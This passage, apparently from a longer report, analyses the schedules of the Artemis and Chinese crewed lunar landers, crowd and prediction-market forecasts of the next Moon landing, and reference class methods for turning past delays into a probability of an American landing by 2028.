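The lander currently has no rocket. On 28 May 2026, a New Glenn exploded during an engine test and damaged the only working launch pad for that rocket (Tech Times, *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026*, 2026). Blue Origin promised to fly again by the end of the year, but many in the industry expected the pad repairs alone to take at least a year. The company is now aiming for January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports*, 2026). If that date holds, the delay would be short by the industry's standards.

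Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers* (2026) reports that NASA looked for another way to launch the cargo lander. The crewed lander would be hard to move to another rocket because Blue Origin designed it for New Glenn's nose cone, which is seven metres wide, and no other available rocket has one that large.

Neither kind of Blue Moon lander has flown. The cargo lander's first flight was due in the fall of 2026 at the earliest. NASA has tentatively chosen the lander's second flight, in 2027, to carry VIPER, a rover that will look for ice near the pole, jatan.space reports. A successful cargo landing would show that the company can land on the Moon, and would test some systems that the two landers share.

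### What the 2027 docking test will and will not show

Artemis III requires three launches, all from Cape Canaveral. Blue Origin's prototype goes first and can wait in orbit for up to 90 days. Orion then docks with it for two days, and the astronauts go inside to test the life support. After Orion leaves, SpaceX launches a Starship, and Orion docks with that for a day. Trouble with the Space Launch System on the pad delayed Artemis II by two months, and a similar delay after the prototype launches could use up most of the 90 days.

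Both prototypes are incomplete. Blue Origin's prototype has a crew cabin but lacks the engines for a landing. SpaceX's is an ordinary Starship with a docking port and no cabin, so the astronauts will stay in Orion. Starship will fire its engines with Orion attached to show that it can steer the joined spacecraft. NASA wants to know how the two behave together because, during the real departure for the Moon, Orion will travel tail first and the crew will hang forward in their straps.

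The plan apparently includes no transfer of propellant. Artemis III could therefore succeed completely while the hardest part of SpaceX's mission remained untested.

*NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (Wall, 2026) reports that NASA gave more details of the plan on 23 October but no firm launch date. *Artemis 4* (2026), a German version of NASA's announcement, says that both companies have simplified their designs and adjusted how they will fly the missions. In June Isaacman said NASA would not launch Artemis III until it could reduce the risk of the landing enough, and that for now this meant testing both landers. A delay to either lander can therefore hold up the test, even though NASA needs only one for the first landing.

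### The March 2026 audit and the safety panel

NASA's inspector general reported in an audit published on 10 March 2026 that the price of SpaceX's lander contract had risen by 6% and the price of Blue Origin's by less than 1%. NASA had committed almost $7 billion to the two landers since 2019 and expected to have spent more than $18 billion by 2030.

Both landers were late. Their stable costs don't show otherwise, because under a fixed-price contract the company pays for most of its own overruns. SpaceX's lander was about two years behind its original schedule and would not be ready for the landing then planned for June 2027, The Journal of Space Commerce reports. Blue Origin's was at least eight months behind, according to isstracker.pl's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development*.

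The auditors found that SpaceX's refuelling test between two Starships had slipped from March 2025 to March 2026. It has still not taken place, so it is at least 21 months late.

Each company must land once without a crew before NASA puts astronauts on board. According to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026), the landers on these test flights can leave out life support, airlocks and, in SpaceX's case, the elevator that takes the crew 35 metres down to the surface. If that elevator broke on a crewed mission, the astronauts would have no other way back into the cabin.

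SpaceX's test lander must lift off again after landing but need not reach orbit, while Blue Origin's must reach orbit. Neither has to dock with Orion. The test landers will also be lighter than the crewed ones and need fewer tankers, so SpaceX's first full refuelling will be for a crewed mission.

NASA says it left life support out of the uncrewed landings after weighing risk, cost and schedule. This should make them happen sooner, but a success will be weaker evidence that the crewed landing is close, because faults in the missing systems can still turn up later. NASA and SpaceX also disagree about whether the lander meets the rule that astronauts must be able to steer it by hand. If they settle this after the final design review, SpaceX may have to change a finished design.

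NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was more pessimistic in February. It thought that getting Starship ready for a crewed landing within the next few years was "probably not achievable", and it doubted that a vehicle six times as tall as it is wide could land safely on rough, dimly lit ground. Starship's third version had not flown then. It has since reached orbit twice, which weakens the panel's case about readiness, but those flights provide no evidence that it can land safely on such ground.

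In July, GAO reported that two Artemis projects had risks likely to delay them. It had also noted the delays to SpaceX's lander. Staff cuts had affected 25 of NASA's 36 large projects.

### China's hardware

China has tested parts of all three vehicles. *China Unveils Their Plan for a Crewed Moon Landing* (Williams, 2026) reports that in 2025 engineers hung the Lanyue lander from cables to test its descent and engine shutdown. The Mengzhou capsule's escape system has worked both from a standstill and at the point in the climb where the air pushes hardest on the rocket. The Long March 10 made a low-altitude test flight in 2026.

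China's crewed space agency said on 24 November that Lanyue's first flight was on schedule, according to Xinhua. However, Chinese officials are often slow to announce delays.

China's uncrewed flights should test more of the mission than the American ones. According to David, Wang Xiang told Chinese television that Lanyue would enter lunar orbit, dock with Mengzhou, land, take off and dock again, all without a crew. The lander will also measure dust and temperature on the surface, and China is offering Chinese scientists up to 50 kilograms of spare capacity for experiments.

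Isaacman called the Chinese approach a "credible two-launch architecture" in the remarks Cowing published. If each launch again had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10% in two launches, compared with 46% in 12. But a failure would cause a longer delay, because a lander takes longer to replace than a tanker.

The two-launch plan also leaves little room for extra weight. Williams puts the Long March 10's capacity for the lunar mission at 27 tonnes, and the Lanyue lander weighs about 26. Spacecraft often gain weight during development, and one more tonne would use up the margin. China would then have to lighten the lander or improve the rocket.

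### The remaining steps in order

Most of the dates for the American tests come from Creech's charts, which run from late 2026 to the end of 2027 for SpaceX and to early 2028 for Blue Origin.

| Programme | Step | Latest official timing | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Refuel one Starship from another | Late 2026 or 2027 | Two Starships in orbit at once |
| SpaceX | First launch from Florida | Before Artemis III | A finished pad |
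| SpaceX | Uncrewed Moon landing | Around the end of 2027 | Refuelling test, then tanker flights |
| Blue Origin | Next New Glenn flight | January 2027 | Pad repairs |
| Blue Origin | First cargo landing | 2027 | New Glenn |
| Blue Origin | Uncrewed landing of the crewed design | By early 2028 | New Glenn and the new transfer stages |
| NASA | Artemis III docking test | Mid-2027 | Orion and both prototypes |
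| NASA | Artemis IV crewed landing | Early 2028 | Artemis III, an uncrewed landing by the same type of lander, and spacesuits |
| China | Long March 10 test flight | No date given | Joint exercises at Wenchang |
| China | Uncrewed Mengzhou flight | 2027 | Long March 10A |
| China | Uncrewed Lanyue landing | 2028 | Long March 10 |
| China | Full rehearsal without a crew | 2029 | A working capsule, lander and pair of rockets |
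| China | Crewed landing | "By 2030" | The rehearsal |

NASA can fly Artemis III before or after SpaceX's refuelling test, because the prototype lander stays in Earth orbit and needs no extra propellant. SpaceX can also build the crew cabin while it tests the rocket, and Axiom can finish the spacesuits in the meantime. But the refuelling test, the uncrewed landing and the crewed landing have to happen in that order, because the lander can't reach the Moon without refuelling and NASA won't send a crew in a vehicle that has never landed. SpaceX also has to fill a depot for each landing, though it could start the second filling early if it had enough tankers and launch pads.

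All of Blue Origin's steps depend on its New Glenn rocket. The company's chart also includes the first flight of a larger version from a new pad. If the complete lander needs that version, Blue Origin must prove the larger rocket before its uncrewed landing.

The American schedule is tightest between the uncrewed and crewed landings, for which NASA has allowed a gap of a few months at most. Orion first carried a crew 41 months after the uncrewed Artemis I. The Apollo lunar module first carried a crew in March 1969, just over 13 months after its first uncrewed flight in January 1968, and that crew stayed in Earth orbit. If SpaceX makes its uncrewed landing on schedule at the end of 2027 and then needs as long as Apollo did, the crew will land in about February 2029, just after the president's deadline.

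China's last three flights before its crewed landing must also happen in order. They are about a year apart, so engineers have time to fix small faults but little time to repeat a failed flight.

### What an outpost still lacks

NASA could land a crew with the systems above and still have nowhere for the next one to live. Most of the equipment for an outpost has not reached the stage of finished flight hardware:

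- **Surface power.** Neither the demonstration system NASA has asked for nor the planned reactor has flown.
- **A pressurised rover.** NASA intends to hire SpaceX to deliver Japan's rover no earlier than fiscal 2032, which starts in October 2031.
- **A habitat.** NASA intends to give Blue Origin the job of delivering one no earlier than fiscal 2033.
- **Large cargo landers.** SpaceX and Blue Origin plan versions of their crewed landers that carry about 15 tonnes each, and both depend on the crewed designs working first.
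- **Long-stay life support.** NASA still lists this as a gap to close.

The delivery dates in Creech's slides make an early outpost less likely. The rover, which could serve as a first outpost, can't arrive before October 2031, and the habitat can't before October 2032.

Small deliveries are further along. In June NASA agreed to pay nearly $600 million for the four extra robotic landings due in late 2028, or about $150 million each (Kovac, 2026, *NASA unveils four new missions*). Their cargo helps prepare a site, but a 15-tonne load is almost 80 times as heavy as the average delivery NASA plans for the first phase of its base.

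Refuelling will matter even more for the base than for the first landing. If Starship delivered all 150 tonnes planned for the third phase in loads of 15 tonnes, it would need ten landings. Each would take a dozen tankers, adding 120 launches in all. The number could be lower, because a cargo lander doesn't need propellant to come back and Blue Origin should deliver some of the cargo. SpaceX would still have to make refuelling in space routine, and it hasn't yet done it.

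## Crowd forecasts and prediction markets

NASA gives a date for its next landing but no probability. Amateur forecasters and prediction market bettors give both, and they expect the landing later than NASA does. In November 2025 the middle estimate on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was September 2029. In May 2026 traders on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on future events, put the chance of a landing before 2029 at 41%.

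### How a crowd produces a number

Members of Metaculus compete for points, not money. To forecast a date, each member draws a probability curve over possible dates. The site combines the curves, giving recent forecasts more weight, and shows the median and quartiles. By mid-2025, 97 people had answered Metaculus' *When will NASA next land astronauts on the Moon?* (2021). Their combined median was 19 June 2029. Together they gave NASA a 25% chance of landing by 27 November 2027, and a 25% chance of landing after August 2031 or never.

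For a yes-or-no question on Metaculus, each member enters one probability, and the site shows the median beside a range that measures how much members disagree. In about May 2025, *Will China land the next person on the Moon?* (2020) showed a median of 30% and a range of 23% to 40%, which covered the middle half of the 118 forecasters' answers.

The median keeps a few extreme answers from distorting the result. In *Will there be a sustained human settlement on the Moon*, AlexL asked whether people would have lived on the Moon for at least a year before 2030. In November 2024 the median of 187 answers was 0.3%, but the mean was 3.2%. Six answers of 90% would be enough to cause that difference.

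On a prediction market, a contract typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* explains that demand sets the price, not experts or the operator. At a price of 41 cents, someone who believes the chance is 50% expects to gain nine cents by buying, and someone who believes it is 30% expects to gain by selling. Their trades move the price until buyers and sellers balance, so traders read 41 cents as a probability of about 41%.

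### The next landing

Several forecasting questions cover the next human landing on the Moon. On Metaculus, nagolinc's *Will China land the next person on the Moon?* (2020) covers the race between countries, and *When will the next human being walk on the Moon?* (2018) covers a landing by anybody. Manifold's play-money market *When will a man land on the Moon for the first time* has a separate price for each year. For real-money bets, Solflare's *NASA lands on the moon?* shows Kalshi's prices for an American landing, and Octagon AI's *Which country will be the next to send humans to the Moon?* lists Kalshi's prices for the first country to land before 2031.

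| Event | Site | Date of forecast | People | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lands a crew | Metaculus | 12 November 2025 | 97 | Median 11 September 2029; quartiles April 2028 and August 2031 |
| NASA lands a crew | Kalshi | May 2026 | – | 10% before 2028, 41% before 2029, 64% before 2030 |
| Anyone walks on the Moon | Metaculus | Autumn 2025 | 274 | Median 29 June 2029 |
| Anyone lands | Manifold | June 2025 | 13 | 41% before 2029, 64% before 2030, 92% before 2035 |
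| China is next | Metaculus | 12 November 2025 | 132 | 50% |
| Next country, before 2031 | Kalshi | Late May 2026 | – | United States 54%, China 32%, India 5% |

If the chance of a landing in 2029 is spread evenly over the year, Kalshi's prices imply a median date of late May 2029, about four months earlier than the Metaculus median.

By around 10 June 2026, the implied chance on the before-2030 contract had fallen from 64% to about 55%, based on Coinbase's offer of a $181 payout for $100. The New Glenn explosion on 28 May may explain part of the fall. Trading fees can't explain it, because a fee lowers the payout and makes the implied chance look higher.

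Some of these forecasts contradict each other. A NASA landing would also count as a landing by anyone, so the date for anyone can't be later than the date for NASA. But in December 2024, Metaculus had a median date of 5 April 2029 for the next person to walk on the Moon and 8 February 2029 for NASA. Manifold's traders made a similar mistake in June 2025. Manifold's *What nationalities will be on the moon before 2030* put the chance for an American at 74%, ten points higher than the chance for anyone in another Manifold market.

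Old forecasts probably make Metaculus' lower quartile for the next moonwalk too early. In October 2025 it was 14 November 2026, according to figures listed with Metaculus' *When will the first manned spacecraft touch the surface of any planet* (2018). That meant a 25% chance of a moonwalk within 13 months, although NASA was then planning to land in mid-2027 and China by 2030. Manifold's traders had put the chance of a landing before 2027 at 2%. The moonwalk question has been open on Metaculus since 2018, and some members probably never revised their first answers. Those answers affect the median less than the lower quartile.

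### How many people, and for how long

In autumn 2025, 97 forecasters expected the maximum number of people on the Moon at the same time during 2030 to be 2.17, according to Metaculus' *What will be the maximum number of people simultaneously on the moon* (2022). The American and Chinese plans both start with landing crews of two. In September the quartiles had been 0.7 and 4.5. The lower quartile implies a chance of about a quarter that nobody would be on the Moon in 2030. Five people, just above the upper quartile, would require two crews at once or a larger landing crew than either country initially plans.

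Another Metaculus question, *By 2030, how many people will have ever landed on the Moon?* (2019), had a median forecast of 16.5 in autumn 2025. Twelve people have landed so far, so the median implies roughly two more crews. The lower quartile of 13.6 would imply about a 75% chance of at least one new crew before 2030, compared with nearer 55% in the site's date forecasts. The question opened when NASA was still aiming for 2024, so it may also include many outdated forecasts.

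In autumn 2025, the median forecast for when a permanent lunar settlement will have lasted one year was April 2041, with quartiles of August 2036 and March 2046. Only 69 people had answered. The median implies that people will move in by April 2040, eight years after NASA plans to start assembling its outpost. Drawing a straight line between the lower quartile and the median gives about a 43% chance that a settlement completes its first year before 2040. Musk's city would have to exist by early 2036, and these forecasters gave a settlement of any size less than a 25% chance by then.

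For a settlement on the Moon to have lasted a year before 2030, people would need to move in by the end of 2028, which is the president's deadline for just landing there. By autumn 2025, the Metaculus forecast for such a settlement had fallen to 0.1%, the lowest probability the site accepts.

### What has to happen for a bet to pay

Kalshi's contract pays if an announcement indicates that a crewed NASA mission has landed on the Moon by the deadline, with NASA as the source. The astronauts don't have to go outside or come home. Manifold's *What month will the next human walk on the Moon?* requires at least one astronaut to leave the lander and touch the surface. Manifold's *Will China land humans on the Moon before the US returns astronauts* requires a safe return to Earth. Five traders in that market put China's chance at 46% in February 2026. If an American crew landed in December 2029 and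 died on the way home, people who had bet on NASA would win on Kalshi, but Manifold's market on China and the US would remain unresolved.

Question titles can also mislead. In March 2025, Metaculus' *When will NASA's SLS first launch a person to the Moon?* (2019) had a median of July 2029 from 117 forecasters. Most of them seem to have had a landing in mind, since the question's web address refers to landing a person and the median was close to the one for NASA's landing. A reader of the title alone might conclude that the forecast was three years too late, because the Space Launch System (SLS) sent four people around the Moon in April 2026.

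A forecasting question can stop being useful when plans change. Eleven people gave a median of 1 July 2028 for Metaculus' *When will Artemis 3 successfully take astronauts to the Lunar Gateway?* (2023). NASA has since paused the Gateway and limited Artemis III to Earth orbit, so the median is for a mission that no longer exists in that form and is not useful evidence about the date of a landing.

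### How the crowd's date has moved

When Metaculus opened its question about NASA's next Moon landing in August 2021, NASA was aiming for 2024. By about early 2024, the Metaculus median for a landing by anyone was around 2028, according to a comment on Manifold's *Will a human set foot on the moon*. The table shows the crowd forecasts from then on. The first row covers a landing by anyone, and the others cover a landing by NASA. The last row gives the median implied by Kalshi's prices.

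| When | Crowd's median | NASA's date at the time | Crowd later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Around 2028 | September 2026 | One to two years |
| December 2024 | 8 February 2029 | Mid-2027 | 19 months |
| June 2025 | 19 June 2029 | Mid-2027 | 24 months |
| 2 November 2025 | 28 July 2029 | Mid-2027 | 25 months |
| 12 November 2025 | 11 September 2029 | Mid-2027 | 26 months |
| May 2026 | Late May 2029 | Early 2028 | 14 months |

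Over the roughly 11 months from December 2024 to November 2025, the Metaculus median moved back seven months, a slip rate of 0.64. NASA's date didn't change in that period. The president's order replaced 2027 with 2028 five weeks later, so the forecasters had moved before the agency. The reasons members listed on nagolinc's question included setbacks in the American programme and a Starship schedule they thought too ambitious.

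The gap between the crowd's date and NASA's grew while NASA kept its date and shrank when NASA adopted a later one, so the crowd did more than add a fixed number of months to the official date. Official news still seems to move prices sharply. Octagon AI reports that Kalshi's price for a landing before 2028 fell from 25% to 16% on 3 February 2026, the day NASA postponed Artemis II by about a month. A month's delay to a flight around the Moon is a weak reason to cut the chance of a landing by about a third, unless traders took it as a sign of wider trouble.

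A crowd's slip rate means something different from an agency's, because forecasters who expect delays should already include them in their median. New information should then move the median earlier about as often as later. The median can also move later just because early dates pass without a landing, but almost no one expected a landing in 2025, so the seven-month drift came from bad news or from too much optimism at the start. Applying the slip-rate formula to the crowd's 3.8 remaining years and its rate of 0.64 would give a landing in mid-2036, but it would count much of that delay twice.

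The rate also comes from a short period and a small group. About a fifth of the movement happened in ten days of November 2025, while the number of forecasters stayed at 97. In the same ten days, the forecast on nagolinc's question that China would be next rose from 40% to 50%, as eight more people joined the 124 already there. From December 2024 to the May 2026 market price, the median moved back less than four months over 17 months, a rate of about 0.2. However, Metaculus members and Kalshi traders are different crowds, so part of that improvement may come from comparing the two.

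Between June and November 2025 the Metaculus forecast became later, mainly because members gave up on early dates. The lower quartile moved four months later and the median almost three, while the upper quartile stayed at August 2031. The forecast chance that NASA would not land before 2040 had also fallen, from 6.2% in December 2024 to 3.6% by mid-2025. The newer figure looks low given that the United States has abandoned two of its three Moon programmes since 1989, though neither of those had flown a crew.

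### The record on questions already settled

Nobody has landed on the Moon since these sites opened, so forecasts of a landing by a given year can so far be scored only if that year has passed. Crowds have also forecast nearer events, including robotic landings and Artemis II. The table shows the Brier penalty for five such forecasts. A perfect forecast gets 0, and always answering 50% gets 0.25.

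| Forecast | Site and date | Probability | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew flies to or around the Moon before 2026 | Manifold, April 2025 | 4% | No | 0.002 |
| Crew flies to or around the Moon before 2027 | Manifold, April 2025 | 63% | Yes | 0.137 |
| Artemis II succeeds before 2027 | Manifold, February 2026 | 87% | Yes | 0.017 |
| A new person walks on another world by the start of 2026 | Manifold, April 2025 | 4% | No | 0.002 |
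| At least two spacecraft land on the Moon in 2025 | Metaculus, early 2025 | 93% | Yes | 0.005 |

The average penalty is 0.03, but most of these questions were easy. No agency planned to land anyone before 2026, so the 4% forecast on Manifold's *By the start of 2026, will any human being* required little insight. Metaculus' *Will two or more spacecraft land on the Moon in 2025?* (2025) was open for only a week before the second landing settled it. The question's definition of a landing was broad enough to include that lander, IM-2, which fell over.

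The 63% forecast was the real test because it required judging a delay more than a year ahead. The prices in Manifold's *Will there be a crewed mission to Lunar orbit before 2030?* imply a median date of about October 2026 for the flight. Artemis II flew in April, as NASA had planned, so the agency's date was more accurate than the crowd's. Traders became more confident as the launch approached, and a week before it, 60 traders had raised the price in Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will NASA's Artemis II complete its mission successfully before 2027?* to 91%.

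Metaculus will probably do worse on the next test. In mid-2025, its forecasters put the chance of an American landing by late November 2027 at 25%. In early 2025, traders on Kalshi's *NASA lands on the moon?* put the chance of a landing before 2028 at 17%. NASA now plans no landing before 2028, so Kalshi's lower figure is likely to score better.

Forecasting sites have a good general record on shorter questions, but this is little evidence of how well they can forecast a settlement in 2041. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams of volunteers forecast world events. The winning team did much better than a simple average of ordinary forecasters, and most of the tournament's questions closed within a year. More than 300,000 past Kalshi prices predicted outcomes fairly well, and were more accurate as the contracts approached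 closing.

### Thin markets and money tied up for years

Around 10 June 2026, people held about $320,000 in open bets on Kalshi's before-2030 contract but had traded only about $1,900 in the previous 24 hours, so a single determined buyer could probably have moved the price. The contract's rules bar NASA employees and anyone with important private information from trading, so the people who know most about the landers can't legally correct a wrong price.

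Prices measure probability less exactly when the deadline is years away. Suppose everybody agreed in May 2026 that NASA had a 70% chance of landing before 2030, and could earn 4% a year on savings. The contract had about 3.6 years to run, so its 70% chance of paying $1 was worth 61 cents. The opposite bet, with a 30% chance of paying $1, was worth 26 cents, and people would buy it only if the first contract cost at least 74 cents. The price could therefore be anywhere from 61 to 74 cents without giving anyone a reason to trade. This range would narrow if the exchange paid interest on the bets.

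For very unlikely events, the same effect keeps prices too high. In May 2026, a bet against a landing before 2028 was worth only about 94 cents even if it was certain to win, so nobody had a reason to push the price of the opposite bet below six cents. That price was ten cents, although NASA planned no landing before 2028. According to CryptoSlate's *Human moon landing in 2026?*, 286 traders on Polymarket, another real-money market, put the chance of a landing in 2026 at 3.3% on 12 June. Neither American lander had yet flown to the Moon, even without a crew. India's 5% chance of landing before anyone else is even harder to justify, since its own target is 2040. In general, people who buy Kalshi contracts for less than ten cents lose over 60% of their money.

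A forecast with few participants can look more precise than it is. In May 2026, 13 traders on Manifold's market for the month of the next moonwalk gave about 3% to nearly every month of 2029, so they had a rough idea of the year but no real view of the month. They left 40% for "Other", which covers landings after 2029.

The sites' forecasts are also not fully independent. The Manifold user who reported the 2028 median in 2024 had based a bet on it because they trusted Metaculus more than Manifold. Metaculus members can usually see the current median before entering their first forecast, unlike RAND's experts in 1964. If Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi all point to 2029, that is stronger evidence than one site's forecast but weaker than three independent estimates.

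## Turning past delays into a probability

Prediction markets give probabilities but not the arithmetic behind them. A forecaster can calculate a probability from past delays and show every input, so that others can change any they disagree with. How far to push back an announced date depends partly on why such dates tend to be too early.

### Why announced dates are too early

Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report published in a journal in 1979. They noted that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even after missing many earlier schedules. People think through the steps of their own plan and seldom ask how long similar projects took. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but if there are 20 independent problems, each with a 5% chance,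 the chance of at least one is 64%. Planners who add extra time usually add too little because they stay close to the original date.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, compared predicted and actual completion times for 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses at a Canadian university. On average, the students expected to submit in 33.9 days and took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. Only 29.7% met their own date. When asked for a date assuming everything went as badly as it could, they answered 48.6 days on average, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

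The students' dates were still informative, because those who expected to take longer generally did. The correlation was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. If a date is wrong because of honest optimism, a forecaster should lengthen the predicted time rather than ignore it. NASA's crew systems overran by a larger proportion than the theses, taking a median of almost twice the planned time.

A second cause is understatement to win approval. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) argues that this matters most where projects compete for political support and money. Rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average and roads 20.4% more, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg reasons that honest mistakes should average out near zero and shrink as methods improve. But honest mistakes may not average out among approved projects, because governments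 that choose the projects that look cheapest will tend to pick those whose planners happened to guess too low.

In either case, a forecaster should allow for more delay when a date comes from a bid than when it was set after the contract, and should compare a bid date with dates from earlier bids. NASA's unfinished launch tower was at least four years behind its contract date but not behind its baseline, so an allowance based on baselines would have missed the whole delay.

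Managers also set dates that are hard to meet, to drive the work. Musk does this and says he aims to meet half of his dates, but he meets far fewer. For such dates, how often the announcer has been on time in the past is a better guide than the reasons given for the date.

A deadline can also help people finish. Another of Buehler and colleagues' studies followed 62 students whose assignments had outside deadlines. On average, they expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0, with the deadline at 12.9. The deadline was met by 80.6% of them, but only 38.7% finished by the date they had predicted. Apollo likewise met Kennedy's deadline but missed NASA's working date. Teachers usually set deadlines that most students can meet, but presidents may not. A small discount for a political deadline is therefore reasonable only if engineers helped to choose the date and left a margin.

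Outsiders make the opposite mistake. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when somebody else would finish a task, the observers' dates were too late. If planners have already included a reserve of time, a sceptic who adds a few more years to every date may be no more accurate than they are.

### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg retells the story of a team, including Daniel Kahneman, that worked on a new school curriculum in Israel. The team members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Then one of them, a curriculum expert, tried to recall how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

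The expert's second answer was a rough reference class forecast. For a space project, the method has five steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that resemble the new one.
2. Record how late each of them was, and keep the whole spread as well as the average.
3. Keep the cancelled projects, and count them as not done by any date.
4. Work out how much delay the deadline allows, and find the share of past projects that stayed within it.
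5. Adjust that share only for specific evidence about the new project.

The choice of reference class is the easiest step to dispute. When projects differ too much to compare directly, Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing their overruns as percentages. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, recommend using at least 20 to 30 past projects and warn against removing extreme cases. NASA has developed only five crew systems since 2014, so any percentage based on them is rough. Boeing's Starliner has to be included even though it is an extreme case.

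The last step, adjusting the forecast for the particular project, can make it too optimistic again. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) allows adjustments only on strong evidence that a project is better or worse than past ones. Flyvbjerg and Budzier are especially wary of untried remedies. The planners of Edinburgh's tram expected their contracts to reduce the risk, but the tram cost 52% more than planned.

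Kahneman and Tversky give a formula for how far to trust the details of a case:

estimate = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between past predictions and results, which nobody has measured for crewed landers. Suppose an engineer expects SpaceX's lander to be ten months late, while the typical crew system was 48 months late. If *r* is 0.5, the estimated delay is 48 + 0.5 × (10 − 48), or 29 months. The baseline is February 2028, so the lander would be ready in July 2030. If *r* were zero, the engineer's prediction would not affect the estimate, and the lander would be ready in February 2032.

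### How well the method has worked

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers and found mostly favourable results, with some clear exceptions. Most of the tests concern the cost of buildings, roads and power plants, so they are indirect evidence about spacecraft dates.

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared reference class forecasting with computer simulation, the technique behind NASA's joint confidence levels, and found that reference classes gave better forecasts of both cost and time. However, Cantarelli and colleagues point out that the data came from a single construction project, and that the method did better only when the past projects were similar enough.

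*Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, by Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, tested the method on a larger set of 52 real projects and found a modest average improvement of 4.3 percentage points in the time forecasts. Classes that matched on five properties did about three times as well as classes that matched on one. Adding a further allowance for the spread of past errors made the forecasts too pessimistic and worse than the original ones. These results were preliminary, but they are another reason not to discount a date twice.

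The best-known failure of reference class forecasting is Denmark's project to replace its rail signals. In 2009 parliament gave the national rail network 23.6 billion kroner for the work, with a budget based on the method. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, reports that the project would use up its entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, run at least nine years late and deliver less than planned. He concludes that trying to remove bias is futile, because the people and tools that produce every estimate are themselves biased. One project isn't enough to show that the method fails in general, since even a good forecast leaves some chance of a large overrun. But Themsen's objection about bias also applies to a forecast about the Moon.

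Other critics question whether biased planning is the main cause of overruns. Some of the research that Cantarelli and colleagues review attributes them more to complexity and unforeseeable events. Forecasting from past delays can work either way, because those delays include the effects of whatever surprised the planners. The method is harder to apply to rare types of project. No fusion power plant exists, for example, so some researchers suggest comparing a planned one with other projects that were just as new and complex. A Moon base also needs to be compared with such projects.

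The closest thing to a test in spaceflight is GAO's 2023 estimate for the lunar lander, which was more accurate than NASA's own date but still too early.

### An American crewed landing by the end of 2028

The following three forecasts are new estimates based on the delays set out above. No agency, auditor or market has published them.

SpaceX's lander has a baseline of February 2028, so it can be ten months late and still be ready by the end of that year. None of NASA's five crew systems came so close to its date. With only five cases, that doesn't make the chance zero. A common correction, the rule of succession, adds one success and one failure to the count. If *k* of *n* past projects stayed within the limit, the chance is

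(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule gives 14% for none out of five, or 17% if the Space Launch System and its ground systems count as one case. The middle case below uses 15%. The rule pulls estimates from small samples towards 50%, which is a generous assumption for a project as hard as a crewed lander.

Other classes of past projects give different probabilities. None of NASA's ten robotic lander orders flew within ten months of its date, which gives 8%. One of the four large projects that NASA finished in GAO's latest review did, which gives 33%. Critics could object that the robotic landers came from small companies, or that the four projects include an aircraft and a satellite. The table therefore shows the probability from each class.

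Having two landers helps. If *p* is the chance that SpaceX's lander is ready, *q* is the chance for Blue Origin's, and neither depends on the other, the chance of having at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If each lander has a 15% chance of being ready and their delays are independent, the chance that at least one is ready is 28%. Using 15% for Blue Origin is generous, since its rocket has not flown since the explosion in May. The two landers also share some causes of delay, including NASA's budget and safety reviews. In February both needed refuelling in space with supercold propellant, according to *NASA Makes a “Course Correction” for the Artemis Program*, although Blue Origin has since changed its design. Suppose that if one lander is ready, the other has a 40% chance of being ready instead of 15%. The chance that both are ready is then 40% of 15%, or 6%, and the chance that at least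 one is ready is 15 + 15 − 6, or 24%.

Either lander also needs a successful Artemis III, another rocket and capsule, and spacesuits. NASA OIG identified several companies besides Axiom that could compete to supply the suits, but NASA officials doubted that adding one now would help the first missions. The calculation counts these shared needs only once, since a late suit, for example, would stop both landers. The 60% in the middle case is a judgement, because no past record covers this combination.

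| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class | Robotic lander orders | NASA crew systems | Four finished NASA projects |
| Each lander ready in time | 8% | 15% | 33% |
| If one is ready, the other is too | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| At least one lander ready | 13% | 24% | 50% |
| Test flight, rocket, capsule and suits ready | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| **American landing by the end of 2028** | **6%** | **14%** | **37%** |

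The estimate is about one in seven, with a range of 6% to 37%. The slip rate also gives a date after 2028, unless the slip is measured from NASA's old plan for that year. Kalshi's price in May was 41%, above the top of that range, but traders set it before Blue Origin lost its launch pad.

Past delays are still relevant even though much of the hardware now flies. Orion has carried a crew around the Moon and Starship has reached orbit, but SpaceX's cargo capsule had also been visiting the space station for two years when NASA ordered the crew version, which was still 43 months late. Flying on the Falcon 9, a partly reusable rocket with a long record, didn't prevent that delay.

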